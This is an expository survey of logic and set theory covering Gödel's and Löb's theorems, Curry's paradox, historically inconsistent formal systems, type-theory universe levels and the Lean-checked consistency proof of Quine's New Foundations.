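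Kanamori thinks the new picture came out of long experience with the subject. An earlier talk, *Zermelo and Set Theory* (Kanamori, 2004), dates Zermelo's "simple and workable axiomatization" to the first decade of the century and his cumulative view to two decades later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that the idea of sets as formed in stages came "only post facto", when mathematicians had already developed and systematized a great deal of set theory. Cantor usually considered sets of one kind of thing, such as numbers or points, and did not form sets of sets of sets. If axioms should not be fixed until the concept is clear, Zermelo's axioms of 1908 were premature, yet nobody has found a contradiction in them.

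### Whether the stages justify the axioms

Gödel thought the picture of sets formed in stages was more than an excuse for axioms that people had already chosen. He suggested it as a concept of set in 1933 and defended it in 1947, when he contrasted it with the idea that a set results from dividing all existing things into two groups. The paradoxes affect only the second idea, since Russell's set comes from dividing everything into what belongs to itself and what does not. If we instead start with some objects and repeatedly form sets of what we already have, we never reach a point where we could form Russell's set. In 1971 the philosopher George Boolos argued that forming sets in stages is a natural idea, which someone could have had without hearing of the paradoxes.

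Boolos stated principles about stages and derived most of the axioms from them. Separation follows because the members of a set are all available before the stage at which the set appears, so any selection of them can also form a set at that stage. For the same reason, all the subsets of a set have appeared by the time the set does, so its power set can appear at the next stage. Anyone who accepts this account has a reason to think that these axioms are true, and therefore consistent, which Zermelo could not offer in 1908. But the reason is only as strong as the account of stages, which assumes that there are infinitely many stages and another one after them.

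Replacement is harder to justify in this way. The set of natural numbers appears at the first stage after ω, its power set at the second, the next power set at the third, and so on. A set containing all of these can appear only after all of those stages. If the stages stopped before that point, the sets already formed would satisfy all of Zermelo's 1908 axioms but not replacement. We could add that the stages go on as far as possible, but it is unclear what this means unless we already have something like replacement in mind. Boolos thought the reason for accepting replacement was that it has many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones. Whitehead and Russell had defended the axiom of reducibility in nearly the same terms.

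Limitation of size has the opposite strengths. It leads directly to replacement, but it gives no obvious reason to think that the power set of an infinite set is small enough to be a set. The standard axioms therefore seem to draw on two different ideas, neither of which clearly supports them all.

Talk of "forming" sets is also a metaphor, since nobody makes them and the stages do not occur in time. If taken literally, it would be open to the objection about time that Zermelo made to Cantor. Defenders can say that "earlier" only means that a set depends on its members, but they then need to explain this dependence.

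The phrase "all sets" also remains a problem. The axioms begin with words like "for every set", which seem to refer to all the sets there are. If these form a definite collection, it is hard to say why that collection could not itself be a set at a further stage. Zermelo's sequence of domains allows for this, because all the sets in one domain form just another set in a larger one. But then "every set" only ever covers the sets in some domain, and even the claim that each domain has a larger one seems to be about all domains. The alternative is that the phrase does cover absolutely all sets, but that these sets do not make up a single thing. Cantor told Dedekind something close to this in 1899, but Dedekind could not understand him.

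## What consistent systems cannot prove about themselves, 1931–1955

Russell's types and Zermelo's axioms block the paradoxes by limiting which sets people can describe or assume. Neither limits ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to bring self-reference back. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel used this to prove that *Principia Mathematica*, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and the standard axioms of arithmetic all leave some questions about whole numbers open, and that adding more axioms does not change this. The first two systems covered all the methods of proof that mathematicians then used, so one might expect, Gödel wrote, that their axioms settle every question their languages can express. David Hilbert had assumed in 1928 that the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete in this way.

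### Coding proofs as numbers

A formula is a finite string of signs, and a proof is a finite list of formulas. Gödel gave each sign a number. For example, 0 has the number 1, and S, which means "the successor of", has the number 3. To code a string, he raised the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, in order, to the numbers of its signs and multiplied the results. The string S0, which names the number 1, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0, which names 2, has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080. Every number has only one factorization into primes, so factorizing 1,080 recovers SS0. The codes grow quickly, so "0 = 0", which takes sixteen signs in Gödel's basic notation, has a code with 1,016 digits. The same method turns a list of formulas, such as a proof, into a single number.

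Because checking a proof is mechanical, "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a statement of arithmetic, much like "x is divisible by y". Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the whole numbers, has axioms for 0, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. For any two particular numbers x and y, it can either prove or disprove that x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y.

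We write □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A". If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because it can verify the code of the actual proof. But if it does not prove A, it may be unable to prove "not □A", which is a claim about infinitely many numbers.

The theory of types makes "x is a member of x" ungrammatical, but it does not stop us from putting a formula's own code into the formula, since the code is just a number. Let A(x) be any condition on numbers. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with the numeral for n. The formula A(d(x)) has some code, k. Replacing x with k gives the sentence A(d(k)), which we can call D. By the definition of d, the number d(k) is the code of D. The system can verify this, so it proves:

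D if and only if A(the code of D).

This result is the diagonal lemma. Gödel proved only the case he needed, and Rudolf Carnap apparently found the general lemma in 1934. The lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns that the common description of D, as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A, suggests too much. Gödel also denied that such a sentence is circular. It concerns a formula specified by a calculation, and we find that this formula is the sentence itself only when we carry out the calculation.

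### The two incompleteness theorems

Applying the lemma to "is not provable" gives a sentence G for which the system proves:

G if and only if not □G.

If the system proves G, then it also proves □G, because it can verify the proof, and it proves "not □G" from the equivalence. A consistent system therefore does not prove G.

Suppose instead that it proves "not G". Then it proves □G, so it proves that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, and the system can show this for each number individually. This would make the system unsound, though not necessarily inconsistent. Gödel ruled out this case by assuming something slightly stronger than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough. The first incompleteness theorem, with Rosser's improvement, is that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic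 has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

G is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable, so G is true if the system is consistent. It is unprovable only in that system, and we could add it as an axiom. But the enlarged system has more proofs, so "provable" has a different definition and the lemma yields a new unprovable sentence. The theorem does not apply to some weaker or different theories. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has both.

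Gödel's original proof covered a variant of the system of *Principia* and certain extensions of it. Nobody could state the theorem for all formal systems until someone had defined "mechanical procedure" exactly. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed definitions between 1934 and 1937 that turned out to be equivalent. Mathematicians had recognized mechanical methods informally since antiquity, which is enough to show that a method exists, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible method. This supports Wang's view that some exact definitions have to come early.

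The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Let ⊥ stand for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that "not □⊥" expresses the system's consistency. We have just shown that if the system is consistent, it does not prove G. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that "not □⊥" implies G. If it also proved "not □⊥", it would prove G, which no consistent system does. John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and had found the second independently by November.

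A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem does not rule out consistency proofs by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent by extending induction from the natural numbers to the ordinals below an infinite ordinal called ε₀. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove this form of induction.

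The second theorem also depends on how we define "provable". Rosser counted a sentence as provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code. In a consistent system, the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet the system can prove its own consistency if we express it in Rosser's terms. So two exact definitions can pick out the same sentences even though the system proves different things about each definition. We can't tell from the notation which definition expresses the idea we had in mind.

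### Tarski's theorem on truth

Gödel had arrived at incompleteness by trying to define truth. In 1930 he was trying to prove the theory of the real numbers consistent and needed a definition of arithmetical truth. He ran into the liar paradox, which comes from a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true, and concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. This result is now named after the logician Alfred Tarski.

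Suppose a system has a formula "True" such that, for every sentence A, it proves:

True(A) if and only if A.

Suppose a system with enough arithmetic has a formula True for which it proves "True(S) if and only if S" for every sentence S in its language. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K for which the system also proves "K if and only if not True(K)", which contradicts "True(K) if and only if K". A consistent system therefore has no such formula, and anyone defining truth for its language has to do so in another language. Whitehead and Russell had already divided truth into levels as a precaution. Tarski's theorem shows that some such division is unavoidable if the definition is to imply all the equivalences "True(S) if and only if S".

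Provability can be defined in arithmetic but truth cannot, so the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. This short argument shows that every sound system of arithmetic leaves some truth unproved, but it doesn't supply an example. Gödel published a longer proof because some of the philosophers around him in Vienna thought the notion of truth was suspicious or even meaningless.

### Reflection principles and Henkin's question

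People who use a formal system usually assume that whatever it proves is true. Without a truth formula, the system's language cannot express this in one sentence, but it can express it separately for each sentence A:

□A → A,

where the arrow means "if … then". These sentences together make up the system's reflection principle. If we take ⊥ for A, the result is equivalent to "not □⊥", which a consistent system cannot prove. In 1933 Gödel remarked that no system containing arithmetic proves all of its own reflection principle (he was assuming consistency). He did not say which instances it can prove.

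In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied that the answer depends on the formula used for "provable". Henkin suggested simple examples of Kreisel's point, which Halbach and Visser discuss in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014). Let t be the sentence's code. If "provable" means "has the code t or has a proof", the sentence is provable, since it does have the code t. If "provable" means "does not have the code t and has a proof", the sentence is disprovable. Both formulas pick out exactly the provable sentences. Henkin objected that neither expresses provability, so his question remained open for the ordinary formula.

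### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb settled the matter in a four-page note. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed conditions that the ordinary provability formula meets. Three of them are enough for the proof:

- (a) If the system proves A, it proves □A.
- (b) The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) The system proves □A → □□A.

Löb's theorem is that if a system of this kind proves □P → P, then it proves P. To prove it, we assume that the system proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to □L → P. The system then proves each of the following:

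1. L → (□L → P), which is half of that equivalence.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. L, from line 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. The same holds for any arithmetical statement P. Peano arithmetic proves □P → P only when it also proves P, and the conditional then follows trivially. This result later caused difficulties for designers of agents that rely on proofs.

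Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H. The system therefore proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Löb first applied his method only to this sentence, and the referee of his paper suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is ⊥, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*. The second theorem also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose a system proves □P → P but not P. Adding "not P" as an axiom then gives a consistent system. This enlarged system proves "not □P", which means that adding "not P" causes no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

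### Curry's paradox

Löb's proof has the same form as a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (1942). Let P be any sentence. By unrestricted comprehension, there is a set C of all x such that, if x is a member of x, then P. Hence:

C ∈ C if and only if (C ∈ C → P).

1. Suppose that C ∈ C.
2. By the definition of C, C ∈ C → P.
3. From lines 1 and 2, P.
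4. Supposing C ∈ C has led to P, so C ∈ C → P.
5. By the definition of C, this is enough for C ∈ C.
6. From lines 4 and 5, P.

Since P could be anything, naive set theory proves every sentence. If P is an obvious falsehood, C is Russell's set. Unlike Russell's argument, Curry's does not use the word "not", so we cannot escape it by weakening the logic of negation. Löb's note ends with a version about truth, which the referee also suggested, that starts from "If this sentence is true, then so is A". He recommended it as a test for inconsistency in systems without a negation sign.

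Curry stated his paradox for systems that describe functions and what they apply to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox*, he thought banning the paradoxical expressions would be a mistake, because a system that contains them lets us analyse the paradox. He concluded that they are meaningful but do not stand for propositions, so the laws of logic for propositions do not apply to them.

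The two arguments differ at one point:

| | Curry's argument | Löb's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | C ∈ C if and only if (C ∈ C → P) | L if and only if (□L → P) |
| Supposition | C ∈ C | □L |
| Consequence | P | □P |
| Further premise needed | none | □P → P |
| Result | The system proves every P | The system proves P if it proves □P → P |

The definition of C takes us directly from C ∈ C to the condition for membership. □L gives only the provability of the corresponding condition, so we reach □P and still have to derive P from it. If we replace □ with a truth formula, the missing premise becomes "if P is true, then P", which follows from the equivalences in Tarski's theorem. A system that has these equivalences for all its own sentences therefore proves everything, as Frege's did. Ordinary arithmetic has no corresponding axiom for provability, so the same construction gives a limit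 theorem, a result about what no consistent system of a certain kind can do. All these cases involve self-reference, so it cannot be what makes some of them contradictory.

### Adding the missing principle

We can still add a reflection principle to a system from outside. Call Peano arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. If T₀ is sound, the new axioms are true, so T₁ is sound too. T₁ is also stronger, because it proves that T₀ is consistent. But the new axioms cover only proofs in T₀, not the further proofs in T₁. We can add a reflection principle for T₁ to get T₂, and so on.

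The series can continue past the finite stages with T_ω, which contains the axioms of all of them. Each proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some Tₙ. T_ω can prove any instance of the reflection principle for any particular Tₙ, but not its own reflection principle in full. That requires T_ω₊₁, and the construction continues through further ordinals.

In 1939 Turing studied progressions of systems in which each step adds a statement that the previous system is consistent. He found that every true sentence of the form "all numbers have property F", where a machine can check F for each number, is provable just after ω, the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger reflection principle and showed that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. These results are consistent with Gödel's because they depend on how the infinite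 stages are described. Each stage needs a description that a machine can use, and many are possible. Turing's proof uses one with the sentence in question built into it, so we would already have to know that the sentence is true to know that the description is legitimate.

No consistent stage proves its own soundness. As long as a machine can list a stage's axioms, the stage is a formal system and Gödel's second theorem applies to it. Combining all the stages does not avoid this, because no mechanical test identifies the legitimate descriptions, and the combination would not be a formal system. Adding a system's own consistency as an axiom also fails. The diagonal lemma lets us define a system whose axioms are those of Peano arithmetic and the statement that the system itself is consistent. This system proves its own consistency in one line, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent.

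### A consistent system with a false axiom

Gödel's second theorem also provides a system that is consistent but wrong about arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, then it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces a consistent system, U, whose new axiom is false.

U proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. It also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code such a proof. These theorems do not contradict one another, because a proof in U can use only finitely many of them. There are domains in which all of U's axioms are true, but they contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones, and one of these extra numbers satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1.

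A machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and stops only when it finds one would run forever, but U proves that it eventually stops. Nobody could refute U by watching the machine, because however long it has run, it might still stop later. A critic of U has to rely on knowledge of numbers that U's axioms do not supply.

U also proves something false about itself. It includes all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so it proves that U is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence is provable in U. But U is consistent, so many sentences are not provable in it. Kreisel's test for whether a formula expresses provability in a system was whether the system proves the formula of exactly the provable sentences. Halbach and Visser point out that the usual provability formula fails this test in systems like U.

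### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere stated a common form for these diagonal arguments. Suppose we assign to each member x of a collection A a function fₓ from A to a collection B, and every function from A to B is assigned to some member of A. For any function g from B to B, the function that takes each x to g(fₓ(x)) is then f_d for some d. Therefore f_d(d) = g(f_d(d)), so g leaves the value f_d(d) unchanged. If B contains only "yes" and "no", swapping them leaves neither unchanged, so no such assignment exists, which is Cantor's theorem. Lawvere's version also applies to restricted classes of functions, such as those a formal language can define. In arithmetic, we can let B consist of sentences, counting two as the same if the system proves them equivalent. The function that takes each sentence S to "not □S" then leaves G unchanged, and the one that takes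 S to "□S → P" leaves L unchanged.

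## Later inconsistent systems and the recovery of Frege's arithmetic, since 1932

Frege published his axioms before anyone knew of Russell's paradox. Later logicians knew it well, yet several of them also proposed, in good faith, systems or axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. Four cases stand out:

| Proposal | Assumption at fault | Who found the contradiction | Years taken | What survived |
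|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonzo Church's logic, 1932 | Any function can apply to anything, including itself, in a system that also has rules for "if … then" | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | 3 | The lambda calculus |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, 1940 | A class can be a member of others even if its definition refers to all classes | Rosser, 1942 | 2 | The same system with a narrower rule |
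| Per Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | There is a type of all types, and it belongs to itself | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | 1 | Type theory with levels |
| William Reinhardt's large cardinal, 1967 | The universe of sets can be mapped into itself, moving some sets but preserving every truth | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | 4 | Weaker axioms of the same kind |

Frege's system lasted nine years, longer than any of these, perhaps because few people studied it. The table leaves out the systems that survived, so it cannot show how often new axioms fail. But it shows that knowing the old paradoxes was not enough to prevent new ones. Rosser derived a version of the Burali-Forti paradox 45 years after the original, and Girard derived another 75 years after it.

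In *Mathematical Logic*, as in von Neumann's system, some classes can be members of other classes and some cannot. Quine let a class be a member if its definition fitted a pattern from his earlier set theory, New Foundations, even if the definition referred to all classes. Rosser and Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, independently found that this rule leads to a contradiction. In 1950 Hao Wang narrowed the rule so that these definitions can refer only to classes that can be members. He proved that the repaired system is consistent if New Foundations is.

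Reinhardt's axiom extrapolated from mappings that set theorists had already studied, which take the universe of sets into a part of itself and preserve the truth of every statement about sets. The more sets that part contains, the stronger the axiom that such a mapping exists. Reinhardt proposed the extreme case, in which the part is the whole universe. Kunen used the axiom of choice to prove that the only such mapping leaves every set where it is. Set theorists still study slightly weaker axioms, which apply the mapping only to the sets below a certain stage, and nobody has found a contradiction in them. It is still unknown whether Reinhardt's axiom is consistent with set theory without choice.

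### How the lambda calculus survived

Church wanted a logic without types and hoped to avoid the paradoxes by limiting the law that every proposition is either true or false. Unlike Frege, he wrote that he could only conjecture whether his system was consistent, and he proposed to find out by working through its consequences. He soon found a contradiction and published corrected axioms in 1933, but his students Kleene and Rosser showed that these were inconsistent too.

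In Church's notation, λx.M is the function that takes x to M. We apply a function by putting its argument in place of x, so (λx. x + 3) 4 becomes 4 + 3. A function can also take itself as its argument. Let r be λx. not (x x), the function that applies x to itself and denies the result. Then:

r r = not (r r).

This is Russell's paradox for functions. Church could reply that r r is neither true nor false. But Curry's paradox doesn't use "not". If c is λx. (x x → P), then c c equals (c c → P), and P follows. Church's rules for "if … then" were too narrow for this argument, so Kleene and Rosser had needed a much longer one, based on a paradox about definable numbers.

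In 1942 Curry identified two features that no consistent system can combine: every expression containing x defines a function of x, and whenever we can derive B from A, we can prove A → B. Russell's types restrict which expressions define functions. Church kept all the functions and removed the logic, leaving the lambda calculus, which has rules for calculating with functions but no propositions.

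Programmers can use self-application in this calculus to repeat a procedure. For any function f, let s be λx. f (x x). Then s s = f (s s), and if we keep replacing s s with f (s s), we get f (f (f (…))). For example, let f turn any procedure g into the procedure "given n, answer 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n times g(n − 1)". Then s s computes the factorial of n, because it produces another copy of f whenever it has to compute the next smaller factorial. If f has no stopping point, the calculation runs forever, but it does not prove anything false.

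In 1936 Church and Rosser proved the calculus consistent. It has no sign for negation, so here "consistent" means that it does not prove every equation. They showed that if we calculate an expression in two different ways, we can always continue both calculations until they reach the same expression. The functions λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y are different and cannot be calculated any further, so the calculus cannot prove them equal.

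In the same year Church used the lambda calculus to define "mechanical procedure", and proved that no such procedure can decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable. In 1940 he added types to the calculus and again built a logic on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version, with axioms of infinity and choice, as an adequate framework for existing mathematics. The 1932 system failed as a foundation for logic, but Church might not have arrived at the calculus without that system's formal notation.

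### Girard's paradox and universe levels

Martin-Löf's type theory treats a proposition as the type of its proofs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A false proposition is an empty type, so such a system is inconsistent if one can construct an object of that type.

The 1971 version of Martin-Löf's type theory had a type of all types, which belonged to itself. This was convenient because a general function, such as one that reverses any list, could take the type of the list's items as an argument. Martin-Löf argued that every calculation in the system ends, which would have implied that the system was consistent. As with section 31 of Frege's *Grundgesetze*, a contradiction later showed that the argument could not be trusted.

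Girard first found his contradiction in a related system of his own. If there is a type of all types, the well-ordered types together form a type W. W is also well-ordered, so it is one of the types it collects, and by the Burali-Forti argument it must then be longer than itself.

Martin-Löf and later designers replaced the single type of all types with a series of levels, called universes. Type 0 contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers. Type 0 belongs to Type 1, which belongs to Type 2, and so on. We can still collect all the well-ordered types in Type 0, but the collection belongs to Type 1. It is longer than each of its members but is not one of them, so the argument shows only that no well-ordered type in Type 0 is as long as the collection.

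Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, use such levels today. The levels bring back an inconvenience of Russell's types, since a definition made for one level does not apply to the next. In the proof assistant Lean, a definition can contain a variable for the level, so one definition of "list" works at every level. Users of Rocq, formerly Coq, can usually leave levels out, and the program checks whether they can be assigned. It rejects a definition that would require a level to be below itself.

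The levels block Girard's argument, but blocking it does not prove the system consistent. Wilshaw (2024), in *New Foundations is consistent*, cites a proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean's type theory is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean's universes depend on these cardinals, which also separate Zermelo's domains of 1930.

Some programming languages still have a type of all types. Haskell's main compiler, for example, adopted one in 2016. Haskell programs could already run forever, and programmers do not rely on them as proofs, so the contradiction does little harm.

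### New Foundations

Quine's New Foundations (NF), published in 1937, looked more likely to fail than any of these systems. Its axioms are close to those of naive set theory. *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine’s set theory New Foundations* (Holmes, 2026) traces NF to the simple theory of types, in which raising every type in a theorem by one gives another theorem. Each level has its own empty class, its own class of everything on the level below, and its own number 3, so the theory resembles "a hall of mirrors". Quine proposed dropping the types and treating the copies of each object as one.

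NF keeps the axiom that sets with the same members are identical. Its other axioms state that every "stratified" condition determines a set. A condition is stratified if we can assign whole numbers to its variables so that x and y have the same number wherever "x = y" occurs, and y's number is one higher than x's wherever "x ∈ y" occurs. "x = x" is stratified, so there is a set of everything, which is a member of itself. "x is not a member of x" is not stratified, since x would need a number one higher than its own. This condition is still grammatical, but no axiom implies that it determines a set. The number 3 is again the set of all trios, as Frege intended.

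Cantor's theorem does not rule out a set of everything in NF, because the usual proof fails there. The proof uses the set of all x that do not belong to f(x), and this condition is not stratified if x and f(x) have the same number. NF proves instead that there are fewer one-member sets than sets. NF does not contain the pairing of each x with {x} as a set, because the condition that defines it is not stratified either, so the pairing cannot be used to show that there are as many one-member sets as sets.

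Critics have called stratification a syntactic trick. Holmes replies that the same theory follows from a finite list of axioms that never mention types or stratification. His reply answers the complaint about syntax but does not explain how sets arise, the way the cumulative hierarchy does for Zermelo's axioms.

Logicians tried to refute NF early on. Rosser's *On the consistency of Quine's New foundations for mathematical logic* describes his attempts to derive a contradiction from a strengthened version of NF and explains why each failed. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that NF disproves the axiom of choice, which surprised logicians working on NF. His result also implies that the set of everything is infinite, because NF can prove that finite sets satisfy the axiom of choice. Quine had claimed to prove in 1937 that this set is infinite by listing the empty set, the set containing it, the set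 containing that set, and so on. The list shows that any domain in which the axioms are true is infinite, but it is not a proof inside NF.

*Quine's Set Theory NF* (Forster 2025) explains why Specker's theorem made consistency hard to prove. Most methods that seemed to show NF consistent would also have shown it consistent with choice, so they had to be wrong. In 1969 Ronald Jensen avoided the problem by allowing many objects without members. He proved that stratified comprehension is then consistent, even with the axiom of choice. Quine had considered allowing such objects but thought he could harmlessly rule them out. The difficulty therefore came from combining his unusual axioms about which sets exist with the ordinary axiom about when two sets are identical.

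### Checking the consistency proof

In 1995 Randall Holmes proved that NF is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. In this theory a set can have members from every lower type, and its members from any one of those types determine all its other members. For example, a set of type 5 is determined by its members of type 0 alone, and also by its members of type 3 alone. The theory seemed so strange to Holmes that, after the proof, he no longer had any belief about whether NF was consistent.

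Holmes began claiming a proof of NF's consistency in 2010. In *NF at (Nearly) 75* (2010), Forster still described the question as open. Holmes later called the early argument "insanely complicated and hard to read" and admitted that early versions contained errors. In 2022, Timothy Chow asked Holmes about checking the proof in Lean to settle the remaining doubts (*The consistency of NF in Lean?*, 2022). Sky Wilshaw completed the check in 2024.

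Lean verified that there is a structure in which the axioms of tangled type theory are true. It did not check the step from there to the consistency of NF, which is much shorter and adapts Jensen's proof and an earlier theorem of Specker's. Holmes said in March 2026 that there was a plan to formalize this step too. Lean Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent* points out that Lean also cannot check whether a formal definition matches what people mean by it in English, so someone has to compare the two. Holmes says in *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page* that the formal conclusions do state the right thing.

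The written proof, *NF is Consistent* (2015), has gone through many versions, and Holmes and Wilshaw refined the construction while checking it in Lean. In 2025 Holmes was still preparing the proof for submission to a journal. Specialists already treat the question as settled. Forster describes NF as now known to be consistent, and *What David Teaches Goliath* (2026) credits Holmes and Wilshaw with establishing this. Wilshaw says the proof can be carried out in ZFC, so NF is consistent if ZFC is.

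The doubts about NF took 87 years to resolve, whereas one letter refuted Basic Law V, which had seemed much more natural. But a consistent system need not be the best one to use. Holmes, who has spent decades on theories like NF, thinks mathematicians were right to prefer Zermelo's axioms.

### Arithmetic from Hume's Principle

Much of Frege's arithmetic can also be recovered. It follows from a principle that he discussed in 1884, now called Hume's Principle. If #F stands for the number of things that fall under F, then:

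#F = #G if and only if the Fs pair off one-to-one with the Gs.

Frege decided against using Hume's Principle as his definition of number because it does not tell us whether the number of planets is, say, Julius Caesar. He instead defined numbers as extensions and derived Hume's Principle from Basic Law V. Hume's Principle is consistent by itself, but Basic Law V is inconsistent and also leaves the question about Caesar open.

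In 1983 the philosopher Crispin Wright showed in detail that the usual axioms of arithmetic follow from Hume's Principle and a logic that quantifies over concepts. George Boolos named this result Frege's theorem. Richard Heck later found that once Frege had Hume's Principle in the *Grundgesetze*, he made no essential use of Basic Law V in his arithmetic.

In outline, 0 is the number of things that are not identical with themselves. A number n immediately follows m if some concept has n instances and removing one of them leaves m. Frege's definition of the natural numbers then justifies induction.

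The hard part is showing that every natural number has a next one. Frege did this by counting the numbers themselves, which Russell's theory of types later ruled out. He proved by induction that the number of natural numbers from 0 to n is the one right after n.

Boolos also gave an interpretation that makes Hume's Principle true, with the natural numbers as the only objects. If a concept F has exactly n instances, #F is n + 1, and if it has infinitely many, #F is 0. Any two infinite collections of natural numbers can be paired one to one, so they can share the object 0, while each finite size has its own object. This interpretation needs only the natural numbers and collections of them. Hume's Principle is therefore consistent if second-order arithmetic, the standard theory of those numbers and collections, is consistent. The converse also holds, since Hume's Principle implies that theory.

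Hume's Principle avoids the shortage of objects that made Basic Law V inconsistent, because it needs only one object for each size of concept, not one for each concept. It is false in any finite domain, since two objects, for example, allow three sizes (0, 1 and 2), but an infinite domain always has enough objects.

Philosophers dispute whether this rescues logicism. Boolos objected that a law of logic should not imply that infinitely many things exist. Wright and Bob Hale replied that Hume's Principle explains the concept of number, so anyone who understands the explanation can know arithmetic without observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Hume's Principle as a non-logical axiom. On that view, Frege's mathematics survives without his claim that arithmetic comes from logic alone.

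### Weaker versions of Frege's system

One can also keep Basic Law V by weakening the logic around it. In 1987 Terence Parsons proved that the law is consistent in a system that quantifies over objects but not over concepts. The law then becomes a separate axiom for each pair of conditions, and Parsons showed that these axioms can all be true with natural numbers as the extensions. As in Hamkins's result about standard set theory, the language cannot express the condition behind Frege's contradiction.

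Heck's system of 1996 restores quantification over concepts, but a condition that itself quantifies over concepts does not determine one. Frege's contradiction came from the condition that an object is the extension of some concept it does not fall under. That condition can still be written in Heck's system, but it therefore determines no concept. Frege's failed repair of 1903 had changed Basic Law V and did not restrict which conditions determine concepts.

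Under this restriction, Frege's definition of a natural number no longer supports general induction, because it refers to every property of a certain kind. Russell's orders cause the same problem without the axiom of reducibility. Heck could still derive a weak arithmetic with addition and multiplication. The full strength of Frege's mathematics thus comes from Hume's Principle rather than from a weakened Basic Law V.

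### The bad company objection

Hume's Principle has the same form as Basic Law V. Both assign objects to concepts, with two concepts receiving the same object exactly when a certain relation holds between them. Boolos and Michael Dummett asked why anyone should accept one principle of this form as an explanation of a concept when another is contradictory. Philosophers call this the bad company objection.

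The obvious reply is that Hume's Principle is consistent, as far as anyone knows, but consistency is not enough. Wright, adapting an example of Boolos's, considered a principle that assigns each concept a "nuisance":

Two concepts have the same nuisance if and only if only finitely many things fall under one but not the other.

In a finite domain, any two concepts differ on only finitely many things, so all concepts have the same nuisance and one object is enough. In an infinite domain, the principle needs more nuisances than there are objects. It is therefore true only if the universe is finite, while Hume's Principle is true only if it is infinite, so the two cannot both be true even though each is consistent.

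Wright answered that an acceptable principle should imply nothing new about things other than the objects it introduces. The nuisance principle fails this test because it limits how many stars there could be, which is a good reason to exclude it. Hume's Principle passes because it requires infinitely many numbers but allows any number of stars. However, Alan Weir later found principles that pass the test but contradict one another because they require universes of different infinite sizes.

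A stricter test requires a principle to be true in every domain above a certain size. Any two principles that pass are compatible, since both are true in sufficiently large domains. Hume's Principle passes because, assuming the axiom of choice, it is true in every infinite domain.

Heck showed in 1992 that no mechanical procedure can identify all the consistent principles of this form. Let A be any sentence in the language of Frege's logic without extensions, and suppose a principle says that two concepts have the same object if and only if either A is true or the same things fall under both. If A is true, every concept has the same object, which causes no contradiction. If A is false, the principle becomes Basic Law V. The principle therefore implies A, so a procedure that could always determine whether such principles are consistent could also determine whether any sentence of that logic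 is consistent.

This makes it harder to say that Hume's Principle needs no support beyond its role in explaining what numbers are, though it does not make the principle doubtful, since Boolos's interpretation supports it directly. The stricter test compares infinite domains of every size, so applying it takes a good deal of set theory, a much stronger theory than the arithmetic Wright and Hale wanted to derive.

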